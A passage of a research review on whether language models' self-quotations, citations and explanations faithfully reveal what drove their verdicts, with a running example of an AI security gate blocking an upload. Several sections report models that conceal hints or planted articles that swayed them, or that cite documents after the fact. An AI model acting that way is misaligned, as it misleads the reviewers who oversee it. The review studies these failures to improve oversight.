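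In e-SNLI, one of the datasets, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one example, five children are playing soccer in the first sentence and ten children are playing in the second. People marked "five" and "ten" as the reason for the contradiction. Llama-3-8B gave "children" and "playing", which are both in the text but don't explain the contradiction. The other datasets were the fact-checking set FEVER and MedicalBios, where the model identifies a person's medical occupation from a short biography.

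The table shows how often masking words changed each model's answer, after the researchers had fine-tuned the model for the task. The gradient method scores each word by combining the word's vector with the output's sensitivity to that vector. In every column except the last, each method could mask only as many words as people had marked.

| Task and model | Model's own quotation | Gradient method | Random words | People's choice | Every word |
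|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI, Mistral-7B | 16% | 41% | 27% | 50% | 69% |
| e-SNLI, Llama-2-7B | 33% | 46% | 27% | 50% | 57% |
| e-SNLI, Llama-3-8B | 22% | 46% | 28% | 51% | 81% |
| FEVER, Mistral-7B | 7% | 12% | 5% | 19% | 23% |
| FEVER, Llama-2-7B | 8% | 11% | 7% | 14% | 19% |
| FEVER, Llama-3-8B | 11% | 14% | 9% | 18% | 30% |
| MedicalBios, Mistral-7B | 9% | 17% | 3% | 14% | 85% |
| MedicalBios, Llama-2-7B | 14% | 17% | 5% | 20% | 73% |
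| MedicalBios, Llama-3-8B | 16% | 19% | 1% | 22% | 73% |

The gradient method and the words people had marked both beat the models' own quotations in all nine rows. People therefore identified the words that mattered to a model better than the model itself did, even though they had never seen its internals. On e-SNLI, two of the three models quoted words that mattered less than words chosen at random.

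Fayyaz and colleagues fine-tuned the models because the test hardly worked without it. On e-SNLI and FEVER, the original Mistral and Llama-2 models gave almost every text the same label, so masking every word changed fewer than 2% of their answers. The test would fail for the same reason on a gate that allows nearly everything.

The fine-tuning may have put self-quotation at a disadvantage, though. It trained the models to classify, not to quote, and on e-SNLI the overlap between Llama-3's quotations and the human markings fell from 43 to 30 out of 100. The models also sometimes named too few words, or words that weren't in the text, which left less to mask. On MedicalBios, where the original models already classified 83% to 90% of the texts correctly, the results before fine-tuning were mixed. Masking Llama-3's quotations changed 37% of its answers, compared with 29% for the gradient method,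 but the gradient method did better for the other two models.

Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in text classification*, found less difference between the methods. They used four Llama and Mistral models, without fine-tuning, to judge the opinion in film-review sentences in English, Danish and Italian, and to find signs of forced labour in news articles. They compared the models' quotations with human markings and with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which traces the output's score back through the network to the input words.

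On the English film sentences, quotations from three of the four models agreed with the human markings at 0.53 to 0.60, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The fourth model reached 0.32 to 0.35. The words that LRP selected showed little or no agreement with the human markings. Agreement was lower on the forced-labour articles, from 0.06 to 0.44 depending on the model and the type of evidence. However, when Brandl and Eberle masked the words and measured how far the answer's probability fell, quotations, LRP's words and human markings all had similar effects. By this test, the quotations were about as faithful as LRP's words, even though they matched the human markings much more closely.

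Two features of the experiment limit what it implies for a gate. Brandl and Eberle asked for a quotation only after the model had answered correctly, so the results don't cover mistaken verdicts, which a security team most needs to understand. LRP also gave much of its weight to the task instructions, even though masking words there had little effect on the answer. For a gate, that would be like attributing a block to the company's policy instead of to anything in the command.

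The models were also bad at choosing how much to quote. Without a limit, they returned about 80% of the words in the film sentences, while people had marked about 30%. An excerpt that long would almost certainly contain the cause of the decision, but it would be little help in finding it.

Most of these models are small by current standards, and larger ones may do better. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit an input so that their own decision would change. Larger models succeeded more often, and their edits increasingly targeted the words people considered important. But guiding models with a rationale in the prompt made their edits look more human but made them less faithful. An operator who revises a prompt until the quotations look sensible could also make them less faithful.

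*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most favourable evidence. It tested whether an explanation helps an observer predict what a model will do on related inputs. For 18 leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, explanations improved the predictions by 11% to 37% on a normalised scale. A model's own explanations helped more than those from other models, even stronger ones, which suggests that self-explanations contain some information about the model that an outsider lacks. However, 5% to 15% of the models' own explanations were highly misleading, and the experiment doesn't show whether a bare quotation would help as much as an explanation.

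### Citations for an answer already settled

Systems that answer questions from retrieved documents often add citations, which raise the same problem. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call it post-rationalization when a model answers from what it learned in training and then looks for a document that agrees. Asked for the capital of Germany, such a model might cite a document that says Berlin is the capital. The citation would be correct, but the model would have given the same answer without the document. It might even cite a document about Berlin's nightlife because it contains the word "Berlin".

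The researchers tested Command R+, a model built to answer with citations. It normally writes an answer without citations and then a version with them. They took a short phrase from the model's answer to a question, typically two to four tokens, added it to the end of a different document, and asked the question again. A phrase such as "Emperor penguin" supports no claim on its own, so adding it should give the model no reason to cite the altered document.

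The phrase appeared again in 63% to 70% of the new answers. In those answers, the model cited the altered document for the phrase 12% of the time if it was a random document, 57% if the model had rated it relevant but not cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else. Matching words rarely led to a citation unless the document was also on the right subject.

The 57% applies to phrases planted in relevant documents, not to the model's ordinary citations, so Wallat and colleagues overstate the result when they describe it as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness. They also assume that adding the phrase doesn't change how the model reaches its answer, but a relevant document that now contains the answer could have had a real influence. Still, the test shows how easily a model can cite a document because the wording matches, and many lines in a security log contain the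 same user name, file or address.

### Whether models disclose what swayed them

Another kind of experiment introduces an influence on purpose and checks whether the model mentions it. Sarfati and colleagues did this with the 8-billion-parameter version of the forecasting model. For each of 489 questions, they added one misleading article, written by Claude Sonnet, to the news articles in the prompt. The model adopted the false evidence and cited it on 81.2% of the questions. On 14.7%, it mentioned the article but resisted it, and on 2.5%, or 12 questions, it adopted the evidence without mentioning it.

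The results were less reassuring when Sarfati and colleagues removed real articles. Of 1,303 removals, 460 moved the forecast by more than 5 percentage points. In 107 of those (23%), the written reasoning changed no more than it would have by chance. Some of the forecast shifts may also be due to chance, since each forecast was an average of only three runs. The 23% isn't directly comparable to the 2.5%, because the 23% is based on whether the text of the reasoning changes and the 2.5% on whether it mentions an article. But ordinary log entries are probably more like the real articles than like a planted article that contradicts them.

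The disclosure rate also depends on who counts. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) examined 10,276 cases in which 12 open-weight models had changed their answer to match a hint in the prompt. Three automated judges read the same reasoning and decided whether it acknowledged the hint:

- A search for set phrases found an acknowledgement in 74.4% of cases.
- The same search, with a panel of three language models to judge the cases it missed, found one in 82.6%.
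- Claude Sonnet 4, asked whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer, found one in 69.7%.

The gap was widest for hints in which someone suggests an answer. The search with the panel counted 97.3% of these as acknowledged, while Claude Sonnet 4 counted 53.9%. The two disagreed on 885 such cases, and Claude Sonnet 4 was stricter in 883 of them. A model can write that a professor suggested B, then argue for B on other grounds as if the suggestion had played no part. The choice of judge also changed the ranking of the models, moving Qwen3.5-27B from first to seventh. A vendor's disclosure rate is therefore hard to interpret without the exact question the judge answered.

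The measured rate of acknowledgement also depends on which text the judge reads. In *Lie to Me*, which uses the same models and hints, Young's keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. A company that stores the final answer and discards the reasoning would lose most of these disclosures.

Counting only the cases in which a hint worked has another drawback, because a model that cited every hint as a reason would get a perfect score. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, also counted false attributions. They asked each model a question once with a user's suggested answer and four times without it. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer when the suggestion was present but in at most one of the four runs without it. They counted it as not influential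 if the model gave that answer in at least three of those four runs.

Nine of eleven leading models disclosed influential suggestions in only 1% to 31% of cases. GPT-5 mini disclosed 71%, but it also credited 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference. GPT-5.5 disclosed 55% and wrongly credited 23%. No model scored higher than GPT-5.5's 0.66, which is the average of the share of influential suggestions it disclosed and the share of other suggestions it correctly left out. Guessing would score 0.50.

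Like leave-one-out, this definition misses the influence of a suggestion that made the model more confident in an answer it would have given anyway. For a gate, it would miss the influence of a second warning sign that raised the probability of a block from 0.85 to 0.95.

### Quotations in alert triage

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested self-quotation on security alerts. The study simulated a large company's network, with attacks hidden among ordinary activity. For each alert, Gemini 3.1 flash-lite or Gemini 4 received up to 25 logged events and background on the people and devices involved. The model returned a verdict, a confidence and the identifiers of the events it had relied on.

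Both models cited only events that were in the evidence, so checking whether the cited events existed would have found no errors. But when the alert did involve an attack, only 56% of the events flash-lite cited and 68% of those Gemini 4 cited were part of it.

These percentages measure relevance, not faithfulness, because Canale compared the citations with the known attack and didn't remove the cited events to see whether the verdict changed. An event outside the attack could have caused the verdict, as the hour did for the upload. It could also be legitimate context, such as a normal login that makes a later one look strange. It is also hard to tell how much better than chance 56% is without knowing how many of the 25 events in a typical alert belonged to the attack.

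The verdicts themselves looked stable. All 169 stayed the same when Canale repeated the triage at the setting that minimises randomness, although Canale warns that Gemini 4 isn't fully deterministic at that setting.

The stated confidences were poor. Canale measured them by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. The two models scored 0.25 and 0.18, and a model that always gave 0.5 would score 0.25. Smaller models that Canale had fine-tuned gave a confidence of 0.9 on every answer. Every training example contained that number, so the models had not learned to estimate confidence.

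### Training quotations against ablation

Models can also learn to format citations correctly without learning to choose relevant evidence. *RSAT* (2026) trains small language models to answer questions about tables and cite the cells they used. Without the training reward for faithfulness, the faithfulness score fell from 0.977 to 0.117 for a Qwen model and from 0.972 to 0.031 for a Llama model. The citations were still correctly formatted and pointed to real cells, but the choice of cells was essentially random.

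Defenders of self-quotation can reply that developers should train for the right thing. *SelfCite*, by Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), uses ablation as the reward. The model answers a question about a long document and cites numbered sentences for each statement. Let C be the full document, E the cited sentences, C∖E the document without them, and p the probability that the model would write the same statement. The reward adds two terms:

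probability drop = log p(C) − log p(C∖E)

probability hold = log p(E) − log p(C)

reward = log p(E) − log p(C∖E)

The drop is comprehensiveness on a logarithmic scale, and the hold is the negative of the sufficiency gap on the same scale. When the two are added, the probability from the full document cancels out, so each candidate citation needs only two model runs.

For the blocked upload, the reward for quoting sentence C is ln(0.35) − ln(0.90) = −0.94. The reward for quoting the hour, E, can't be calculated because the worked case doesn't include a run with E alone. But since the probability without E is 0.40, quoting the hour would earn a higher reward than quoting C if E alone gave a probability above 0.16. This reward would therefore probably train the gate to quote the hour.

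Chuang and colleagues used the reward in two ways. In best-of-N sampling, an 8-billion-parameter model wrote ten candidate citations for each statement, and the system kept the one with the highest reward. In preference optimisation, they trained the model on about 2,000 examples to prefer the selected citations to its original ones, so that its first attempt would be better. The scores below, averaged over five datasets, combine how fully the cited sentences support the statements with how few irrelevant sentences the model cites.

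| Method | Citation score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| ContextCite, 256 ablations | 68.9 |
| Original model's citations | 73.8 |
| Best of ten candidates | 77.5 |
| Preference training | 77.9 |
| Preference training, then best of ten | 79.1 |

Training barely changed the correctness of the answers. Because quoting more text tends to raise the reward, the researchers added random nearby sentences to the lower-reward citation in each pair until both were equally long. This kept the model from learning simply to quote more. Without this step, the score on one dataset fell from 71.5 to 60.5, below the original model's 64.1.

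The gain of 5.3 points measures faithfulness only indirectly, because GPT-4o judged whether the cited sentences supported each statement. Citing an irrelevant sentence that had caused the statement would lose points. This also makes the comparison with ContextCite, which looks for causes, somewhat unfair. In questions about documents, the sentence that supports a statement is usually the one that caused it. In the blocked upload they differ, so the reward and the judge would favour different excerpts.

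Zhou and colleagues provide a more direct test, because they use removal both to train the model and to evaluate it. Their method, CREDIT, has a model end each answer with a line naming the information it relied on. The researchers remove each piece of information, see whether the answer changes, and correct the line to match. They then fine-tune the model on the corrected answers. (*Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, a paper from 2025, builds its training examples in a similar way, from words that an attribution method had scored as influential.)

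CREDIT raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0.49 to 0.86 on the measure where the leading models scored at most 0.66. Four open models scored 0.85 to 0.90 on the same test. Correction lines from other, randomly chosen examples left the model at chance, so the improvement came from the removal results and not from practice with the format. Training the model instead to acknowledge influences in its reasoning raised the reasoning's score to 0.74, but the final answer's score stayed at 0.50.

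The trained Qwen3-8B model still made an error in about one of every six answers, mostly by confusing agreement with dependence. When a suggestion matched its answer, it tended to say the suggestion had influenced it, even when it would have given the same answer without the suggestion. The skill also carried over only partly to kinds of information missing from the training data. When Zhou and colleagues trained on users' suggestions alone, the model became less accurate about retrieved passages, tool outputs and other sources. A team that trains its gate this way would need examples of every kind of input the gate reads, and would have to remove each one to find out whether it affected the decision.

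## Treating the excerpt as evidence for a reviewer

An engineer deciding whether the upload should stay blocked may not need to know what caused the verdict. The command would have sent a password file outside the company. If the company forbids that, the block was right, whatever the model relied on. Similarly, an appeal court checks the grounds a judge gave against the law and the facts, without investigating the judge's psychology.

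An excerpt treated as evidence for a reviewer is useful if it lets the reviewer quickly confirm or reject the verdict. Even a self-quotation that had little effect on the verdict could do that. Operators can't use ablation to test whether an excerpt is useful in this sense, because that depends on how people use it.

### Evidence and explanations

*Weakly- and Semi-supervised Evidence Extraction* (Pruthi, Dhingra and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes evidence from explanations. An explanation is specific to a model, and people can't write a correct one in advance for comparison. Evidence is the task-specific information that lets a user quickly verify a prediction, so researchers can compare it with passages that people marked. For example, a model may class the sentence "A horror movie that lacks cohesion" as negative partly because of the word "horror", since horror films tend to get lower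 ratings. The word helps explain the prediction, but no expert would mark it as evidence that the review is negative.

Evidence is supposed to match what a competent person would point to, so Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to using human markings to measure faithfulness doesn't apply here.

Markings take time to produce, so most training texts have only a correct answer. Pruthi and colleagues make use of both kinds of text by classifying first and extracting second:

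p(verdict, excerpt | input) = p(verdict | input) × p(excerpt | verdict, input)

The classifier uses the full input and trains on every text with a correct answer, while the extractor trains on the few texts with marked evidence. The extractor labels each word as evidence or not, and it considers neighbouring labels so that it tends to select phrases. It can also use the verdict, so that it is more likely to select the word "brilliant" from a film review when the verdict is positive than when it is negative. Both parts share one language model and train together.

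The researchers trained the system on 25,000 film reviews with known ratings and 1,200 with marked evidence. Its excerpts scored 46.3 out of 100 for word-level overlap with the human markings. An extractor trained without the classifier scored 42.6, and choosing the words with the highest attention weights scored 27.7. Accuracy on the ratings stayed at about 93%. For propaganda in news sentences, the three overlap scores were 41.2, 39.1 and 27.4. On the film reviews, the method needed only about 100 marked examples to outperform the best alternative. A security team could mark that many old alerts by hand.

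At these scores, the excerpts still differ in many places from the human markings, though a reviewer may need only one of several marked passages. A more serious concern is that the extractor searches for text to support whichever verdict it is given. Given the same film review with a positive and then a negative verdict, it selected different passages. A wrong verdict would therefore also come with the best support available, and the reviewer would have to notice that the support was weak.

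### What good evidence leaves out

If the company's rule has no exceptions, sentences B and C, about the outside destination and the password file, are enough to uphold the block on the upload, and the engineer doesn't have to read the rest or run an ablation. If the rule has exceptions, such as one for encrypted backups to an approved supplier, the engineer also has to check that none applies.

The same two sentences hide the gate's reliance on the hour. Suppose the gate blocks 50 uploads at night in one month, all containing password files. An engineer who reviews the excerpts will uphold all 50 blocks and may conclude that the gate works well, even if it allows similar uploads in the afternoon. The evidence would look weak only if the gate blocked a harmless upload at night, and even then the engineer would not learn that the hour had caused the bad verdict.

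The comparison with a court fails here. People expect a court to apply its stated grounds to the next similar case, but nothing makes the gate's next verdict consistent with the excerpt it gave for the last one.

An "allow" verdict depends on the absence of danger, so there may be no evidence to quote. In the propaganda data, for example, sentences without propaganda have no marked evidence. To check an "allow" verdict, a reviewer has to search the input again. The record could help by listing which files and lists the system checked, but the reviewer would still have to trust that the system hadn't missed anything.

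### How excerpts affect people's judgments

Even when the evidence is good, people may not check it carefully, and may over-rely on an AI system by accepting its output when it is wrong. Bansal and colleagues reported in 2021 that explanations can increase over-reliance, while Vasconcelos and colleagues found in 2023 that they can reduce it. According to the summary in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations help only when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. A short excerpt from a long input could meet that condition.

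Three recent experiments tested material similar to excerpts. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, online workers judged whether sentences written by Gemini were accurate. The main results cover 280 sentences on which an AI fact-checker had low confidence. One group saw the fact-checker's search results and its word-for-word quotations from web pages, but not its reasoning or verdict.

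In *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025), 63 students checked AI answers to arithmetic and reading questions, with up to two minutes per answer. Some saw highlights linking the steps of the answer to facts in the question, and others saw the same answers without highlights. In *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026), 14 people checked the results of web agents, such as the cheapest flat in a city. The system shows the web pages that support the agent's answer, with the relevant parts highlighted. In the comparison condition, people had the agent's full log and links to its sources.

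The table shows how often people judged correctly, with the comparison group's result in brackets.

| Study | Material | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain, Bridgers and colleagues | Quotations, no verdict | 79.3% (71.3%) | 64.0% (61.5%) |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Highlights in the answer | 84.5% (78.8%) | 54.8% (72.2%) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Highlighted web pages | 96.4% (89.3%) | 67.9% (60.7%) |

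The quotations helped when the fact-checker was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Adding its reasoning and verdict raised people's accuracy to 86% when the fact-checker was right, but made them significantly less accurate than unassisted workers when it was wrong.

In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, highlights reduced the average checking time from 62 seconds to 47, but people accepted many more wrong answers. At the rates in the table, highlights improve overall accuracy only if the AI is right more than about 75% of the time. If it is right on 950 of 1,000 verdicts, reviewers with highlights would reject 147 correct verdicts instead of 201, but accept 23 of the 50 wrong ones instead of 14. A security team might not want that trade. The real numbers could differ, because half the answers in the experiment were wrong and people may check less carefully when errors are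 rare.

With HANSEL's highlighted evidence, people reached correct answers in 130 seconds on average instead of 168, and their confidence rose from 4.8 to 6.1 on a seven-point scale. The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant, and the experiment was too small to show whether accuracy improved. Some participants only checked that the agent had taken the expected steps, without looking carefully at whether those steps were right.

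Excerpts can work even when people see the AI's answer. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, gave 162 people facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from science articles. On average, 30% were wrong. One group checked the facts against the full article, another against three passages chosen by a search program, and a third against an AI-written explanation.

| Material | Seconds per correct judgment | Accuracy | Facts accepted |
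|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% |
| Three passages | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% |

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly, but people with the AI explanation detected significantly fewer of the wrong facts. They accepted 86.5% of all facts, although only about 70% were correct. The passages saved time without this effect, though people who used them were slightly too sceptical.

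The difference may come from how the researchers produced the material. The search program ranked passages by the words they shared with the answer, so it could return text that contradicted the answer. The explanation came from a model instructed to justify the answer. An extractor that looks for text supporting a verdict serves a similar purpose, even though it copies that text from the input. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that evidence taken out of context could be highly persuasive, and that readers may find the problem harder to notice in long documents.

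Excerpts save little time when the input is short. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 95 people to judge whether a tutor had praised a student well. Participants took about 6 or 7 seconds per message when they saw only the AI's verdict, and 11 to 13 seconds when they also saw highlights. The highlights did not significantly affect accuracy or over-reliance. An engineer could probably read all five sentences about the upload almost as quickly as an excerpt.

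Reviewers may also stop reading once they have a convenient summary. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people checked an AI's verdicts on factual claims, with two source documents available on the same screen. Among those who received no written explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% to 57% in the groups that received one. People said they had used the documents in 68% of their decisions, more than any other information, yet they accepted 36% of the wrong verdicts. Everyone had access to the documents, so the experiment doesn't show how many wrong verdicts people would have accepted without them.

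### Studies with security analysts

Many of these participants had no professional stake in the answers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found signs that people deferred too readily to AI in nine studies but not in four others, all of which used experts on tasks from their own field. Security analysts might therefore be more careful than online workers.

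*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested this with 167 professional analysts and Microsoft's own phishing triage agent. Each analyst judged 25 emails that users had reported as suspicious. One group saw the agent's verdicts and could open a short written justification for each, while a control group worked without the agent. Two emails in each set had deliberately false verdicts, one "malicious" and one "not malicious", each with a believable justification. The table shows how often analysts judged the emails correctly.

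| Agent's verdict | With the agent | Without the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, and right | 88% | 82% |
| Malicious, but wrong | 46% | 52% |
| Not malicious, and right | 86% | 65% |
| Not malicious, but wrong | 54% | 83% |

The differences for "malicious" verdicts were not significant. But when the agent wrongly cleared an email, analysts who saw its verdict missed the attack 46% of the time, compared with 17% for the control group. The justification for clearing an email was typically a statement that the agent had found no signs of phishing, so the analyst had no particular passage to check.

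The result is harder to interpret because the control group was more suspicious in general, wrongly flagging 35% of the harmless emails compared with 14% for the group with the agent. The analysts with the agent also knew that its "not malicious" verdicts were about 95% correct and its "malicious" ones about 80%, so they had good reason to trust the "not malicious" verdicts more. Because they received the verdict and the justification together, the trial can't show which influenced them. It does show that professional experience didn't prevent analysts from relying too much on "not malicious" verdicts, the equivalent of "allow".

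Bono concludes that analysts gain little by reviewing emails the agent has cleared, since they mostly agree with it. Microsoft's product already closes those emails without review. This saves a lot of time, but no analyst can then catch the agent's most dangerous mistakes.

Excerpts may be more useful when analysts can see where they came from. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI assistant that investigates alerts and drafts reports at a university's security centre. Analysts were reluctant to use its text summaries of search results, even when these were accurate. The researchers then had the software attach screenshots of the original pages, which the text-only model couldn't have made up. Analysts became much more willing to use the assistant, and they kept at least some of the screenshots in 90% of later reports. Only three reports came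 from before the change, so the comparison is informal.

The analysts sometimes used the assistant's evidence without accepting its conclusion. Across 108 alerts, they reused some or all of its text in 91% of reports but agreed with its verdict in only 67%. In many of the disagreements, the assistant called an alert uncertain and the analysts closed it as harmless because they knew what was normal on a university network. This is how reviewing by evidence should work, but nobody independently checked whether the analysts had closed the alerts correctly.

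Some evidence also suggests that knowing the cause of an individual verdict helps reviewers judge it. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) tested four kinds of explanation on 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students. Participants classified 71% of simulated alerts correctly when they read a written justification, and 78% when they read what would have changed the system's recommendation, such as the sender's address not being on a list of known threats. They did about as well, at 82%, with a confidence bar and an optional justification, so causal information wasn't the only way to improve accuracy. The study was small, its author works for a security vendor, and it didn't test excerpts.

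### Showing evidence before the verdict

If the verdict makes people less critical of the evidence, an operator could show them the evidence first. *ContextBuddy* (2025) describes a tool that helps people investigate intrusion alerts by presenting evidence for and against each type of intrusion, without recommending one. The classify-then-extract method could supply similar evidence for a gate, because the extractor can run once for "block" and once for "allow". For the upload, the engineer might see the password file as evidence for blocking and the user's request to share build logs as evidence for allowing.

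But showing both sides may not improve decisions. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues also gave people two opposing arguments from the fact-checker, each with its evidence and verdict. This prevented over-reliance, but people were no more accurate than without assistance, even when the fact-checker was right.

In a later round, after the pool of workers had gained experience, quotations alone no longer improved their accuracy on the difficult sentences. Showing them the fact-checker's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate than when they worked alone. A security team that tests its excerpts on new analysts would need to repeat the test once those analysts have more experience.

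## Do deletion tests measure the model or disturb it?

Experiments with reviewers can show whether an excerpt is useful, but most of the evidence about what caused a verdict comes from ablation. Researchers used it to test attention weights and self-quotations, and ContextCite and AT2 learn their scores from it. If ablation is misleading, many of those test results and scores are too.

The main objection to deletion tests is that a text with a piece cut out may be unlike anything the model saw in training. In the worked case, deleting the sentence about the hour lowered the probability of "block" from 0.92 to 0.40. The model may have relied on the hour, or its output may have changed because it had never seen a description without a start time.

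### Retraining on damaged inputs

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be for images in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their network classified 76.68% of ordinary photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of each photograph's pixels with a fixed colour, the network's accuracy fell to 0.5%. But a new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels still held most of the information, so most of the first network's drop in accuracy came from the unfamiliar input.

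They therefore proposed a test called remove-and-retrain. It removes from every training and test image the pixels that an explanation method scores highest, trains a new network from scratch, and measures its accuracy. If accuracy still drops, the removed pixels held information that the network can't get from the remaining ones. The basic scoring methods they tried did no better on this test than choosing pixels at random.

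Hooker and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in this test, which is that the retrained network isn't the one that produced the explanations. For a security gate, this could hide the fault an operator is looking for. If a developer deleted the hour from every training description, the new gate might learn to block uploads because of the password file and be just as accurate. The test would then rate the hour as unimportant, even though the gate in use depends on it.

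Retraining scores can also improve for reasons unrelated to the model. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred the maps of pixel scores before removing any pixels. Blurring adds no information about the network, yet it improved the result in 76 of 81 comparisons, probably because it caused pixels to be removed in blocks, which destroys more of the picture. When Song and colleagues removed half of each bird photograph at random, retrained accuracy was 71% if the missing pixels were scattered and 28% if they formed a rectangle. A method that selects whole sentences might have a similar advantage over one that selects scattered words.

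### Training the model to expect gaps

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, reject part of Hooker and colleagues' argument. They point out that, for a given trained model, removing the text is clearly what changed the output. They worry instead that a model's response to unfamiliar inputs depends partly on accidents of training, such as its random starting values. Suppose a developer trains a model to judge the sentiment of single words, then replaces a word with a special mask token. The token never appeared in training, so the model's output for it can't reflect anything the model learned from the data, but a reader who sees the resulting score will assume that it does.

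Their solution is to train the deployed model on incomplete texts as well as complete ones. For every training text, they add a copy that keeps only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words, with the same correct answer. This lowered accuracy on complete texts by an average of only 0.7 percentage points across six datasets, and raised accuracy on incomplete texts by up to 22.9 points. It also nearly eliminated the differences between ways of removing words, such as cutting or masking them. In ordinary models, those differences could exceed ten points.

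Explanations often scored worse with these models. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, the comprehensiveness of the best excerpts found by random search fell from 55.8 to 31.6 points. Hase and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar inputs had made high scores easier to get. But a model trained on incomplete texts may also learn to rely less on any one passage, which could explain part of the fall.

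The ranking of the methods changed too. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, ordinary models had a sufficiency gap of 11.9 points with Anchors, a search method, and 20.0 with LIME, which fits a linear model to ablations much as ContextCite does. A smaller gap is better. In the specially trained models, LIME did better, with 27.1 points against 31.0 for Anchors. An operator who chose Anchors based on the ordinary models would have chosen the worse of the two for the specially trained ones.

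Later work builds on the same idea. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) adds a statistical check that the masked texts resemble those the model was trained on, and *F-Fidelity* (2024) also uses fine-tuning to make the tests more reliable. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes such training part of the definition of faithfulness. Scores must predict the effects of a stated set of input changes within a stated tolerance, and the model must have been trained on inputs changed in that way. Under this definition, deletion tests on a vendor's closed gate cannot establish faithfulness unless the vendor trained the gate on incomplete descriptions.

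An operator who can fine-tune a gate could do this, but following the method exactly could teach the gate to block harmless commands. If a training description loses its sentences about the password file and the outside destination, the remaining text may describe a harmless command but would still be labeled "block".

### Correcting for the empty input

Raw scores can mislead even when deletion does no damage. In *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) applied comprehensiveness and the sufficiency gap to passages that people had marked as reasons in six datasets. The passages often scored poorly. Removing them lowered the probability given by RoBERTa, the most accurate of the four models tested, by 0.3 to 0.5 on average. On five of the six datasets, the passages alone were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for one of the much simpler models. These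 results are compatible with the finding of Fayyaz and colleagues that masking words people had chosen changed more answers than masking random words, because a passage can matter more than the alternatives and still have a low score.

Some low scores were the annotators' fault. One annotator marked an album's release date but not its title, so the model couldn't tell which album the date belonged to. Other low scores came from the model's default answer. In one dataset, the task is to decide whether a Wikipedia comment is a personal attack, and RoBERTa answers "no attack" even when the text is empty. An empty excerpt explains nothing, but for a harmless comment it therefore has almost no sufficiency gap.

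Carton and colleagues correct for this by comparing each score with the model's output on an empty input:

corrected comprehensiveness = (full input − input without excerpt) / (full input − empty input)

corrected sufficiency = (excerpt alone − empty input) / (full input − empty input)

Each term is the probability of the original verdict, and higher is better for both measures. Suppose the gate in the worked case gives "block" a probability of 0.30 for an empty description. The full description then adds 0.62. The hour's corrected comprehensiveness is 0.52 / 0.62 = 0.84, and the password file's is 0.02 / 0.62 = 0.03. The password file's corrected sufficiency is (0.35 − 0.30) / 0.62 = 0.08. Its raw probability of 0.35 looked like weak support for a block, but the gate gives 0.30 even with an empty description.

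The correction works badly for many "allow" verdicts. If a gate gives "allow" a probability of 0.95 for an empty description and 0.97 for a harmless command, the correction divides by only 0.02, so a random change of 0.01 in one run would move the corrected score by 0.5.

The scores also depend on when the developer stops training. In Carton and colleagues' experiments, RoBERTa's accuracy settled after one pass through the training data, but both corrected scores kept fluctuating. A vendor's update could therefore change how faithful the excerpts seem without changing the gate's accuracy.

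### Fidelity curves

A single pair of scores doesn't show whether an excerpt contains unnecessary words, because the whole input would score well on both measures. Carton and colleagues therefore remove a growing share of the excerpt's words at random, from none to all in steps of 5%, and calculate the two corrected scores at each step. They average the scores over several trials to produce "fidelity curves".

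| What the excerpt is like | Corrected sufficiency | Corrected comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Brief, with little to spare | Falls fast | Falls fast |
| Repetitive | Falls slowly | Falls fast |
| Padded with irrelevant words | Falls slowly | Falls slowly |
| Made of parts that depend on each other | Falls fast | Falls slowly |

An excerpt might contain five log lines that record the same failed login. Sufficiency falls slowly as the excerpt loses lines, because four support the verdict as well as five. But any removed line returns to the rest of the input, where it can support the verdict by itself, so comprehensiveness falls fast. For the refund of $450 instead of $45, the excerpt needs both amounts. Removing either makes it insufficient, but the removed amount, back in the rest of the input, does little to support the verdict by itself.

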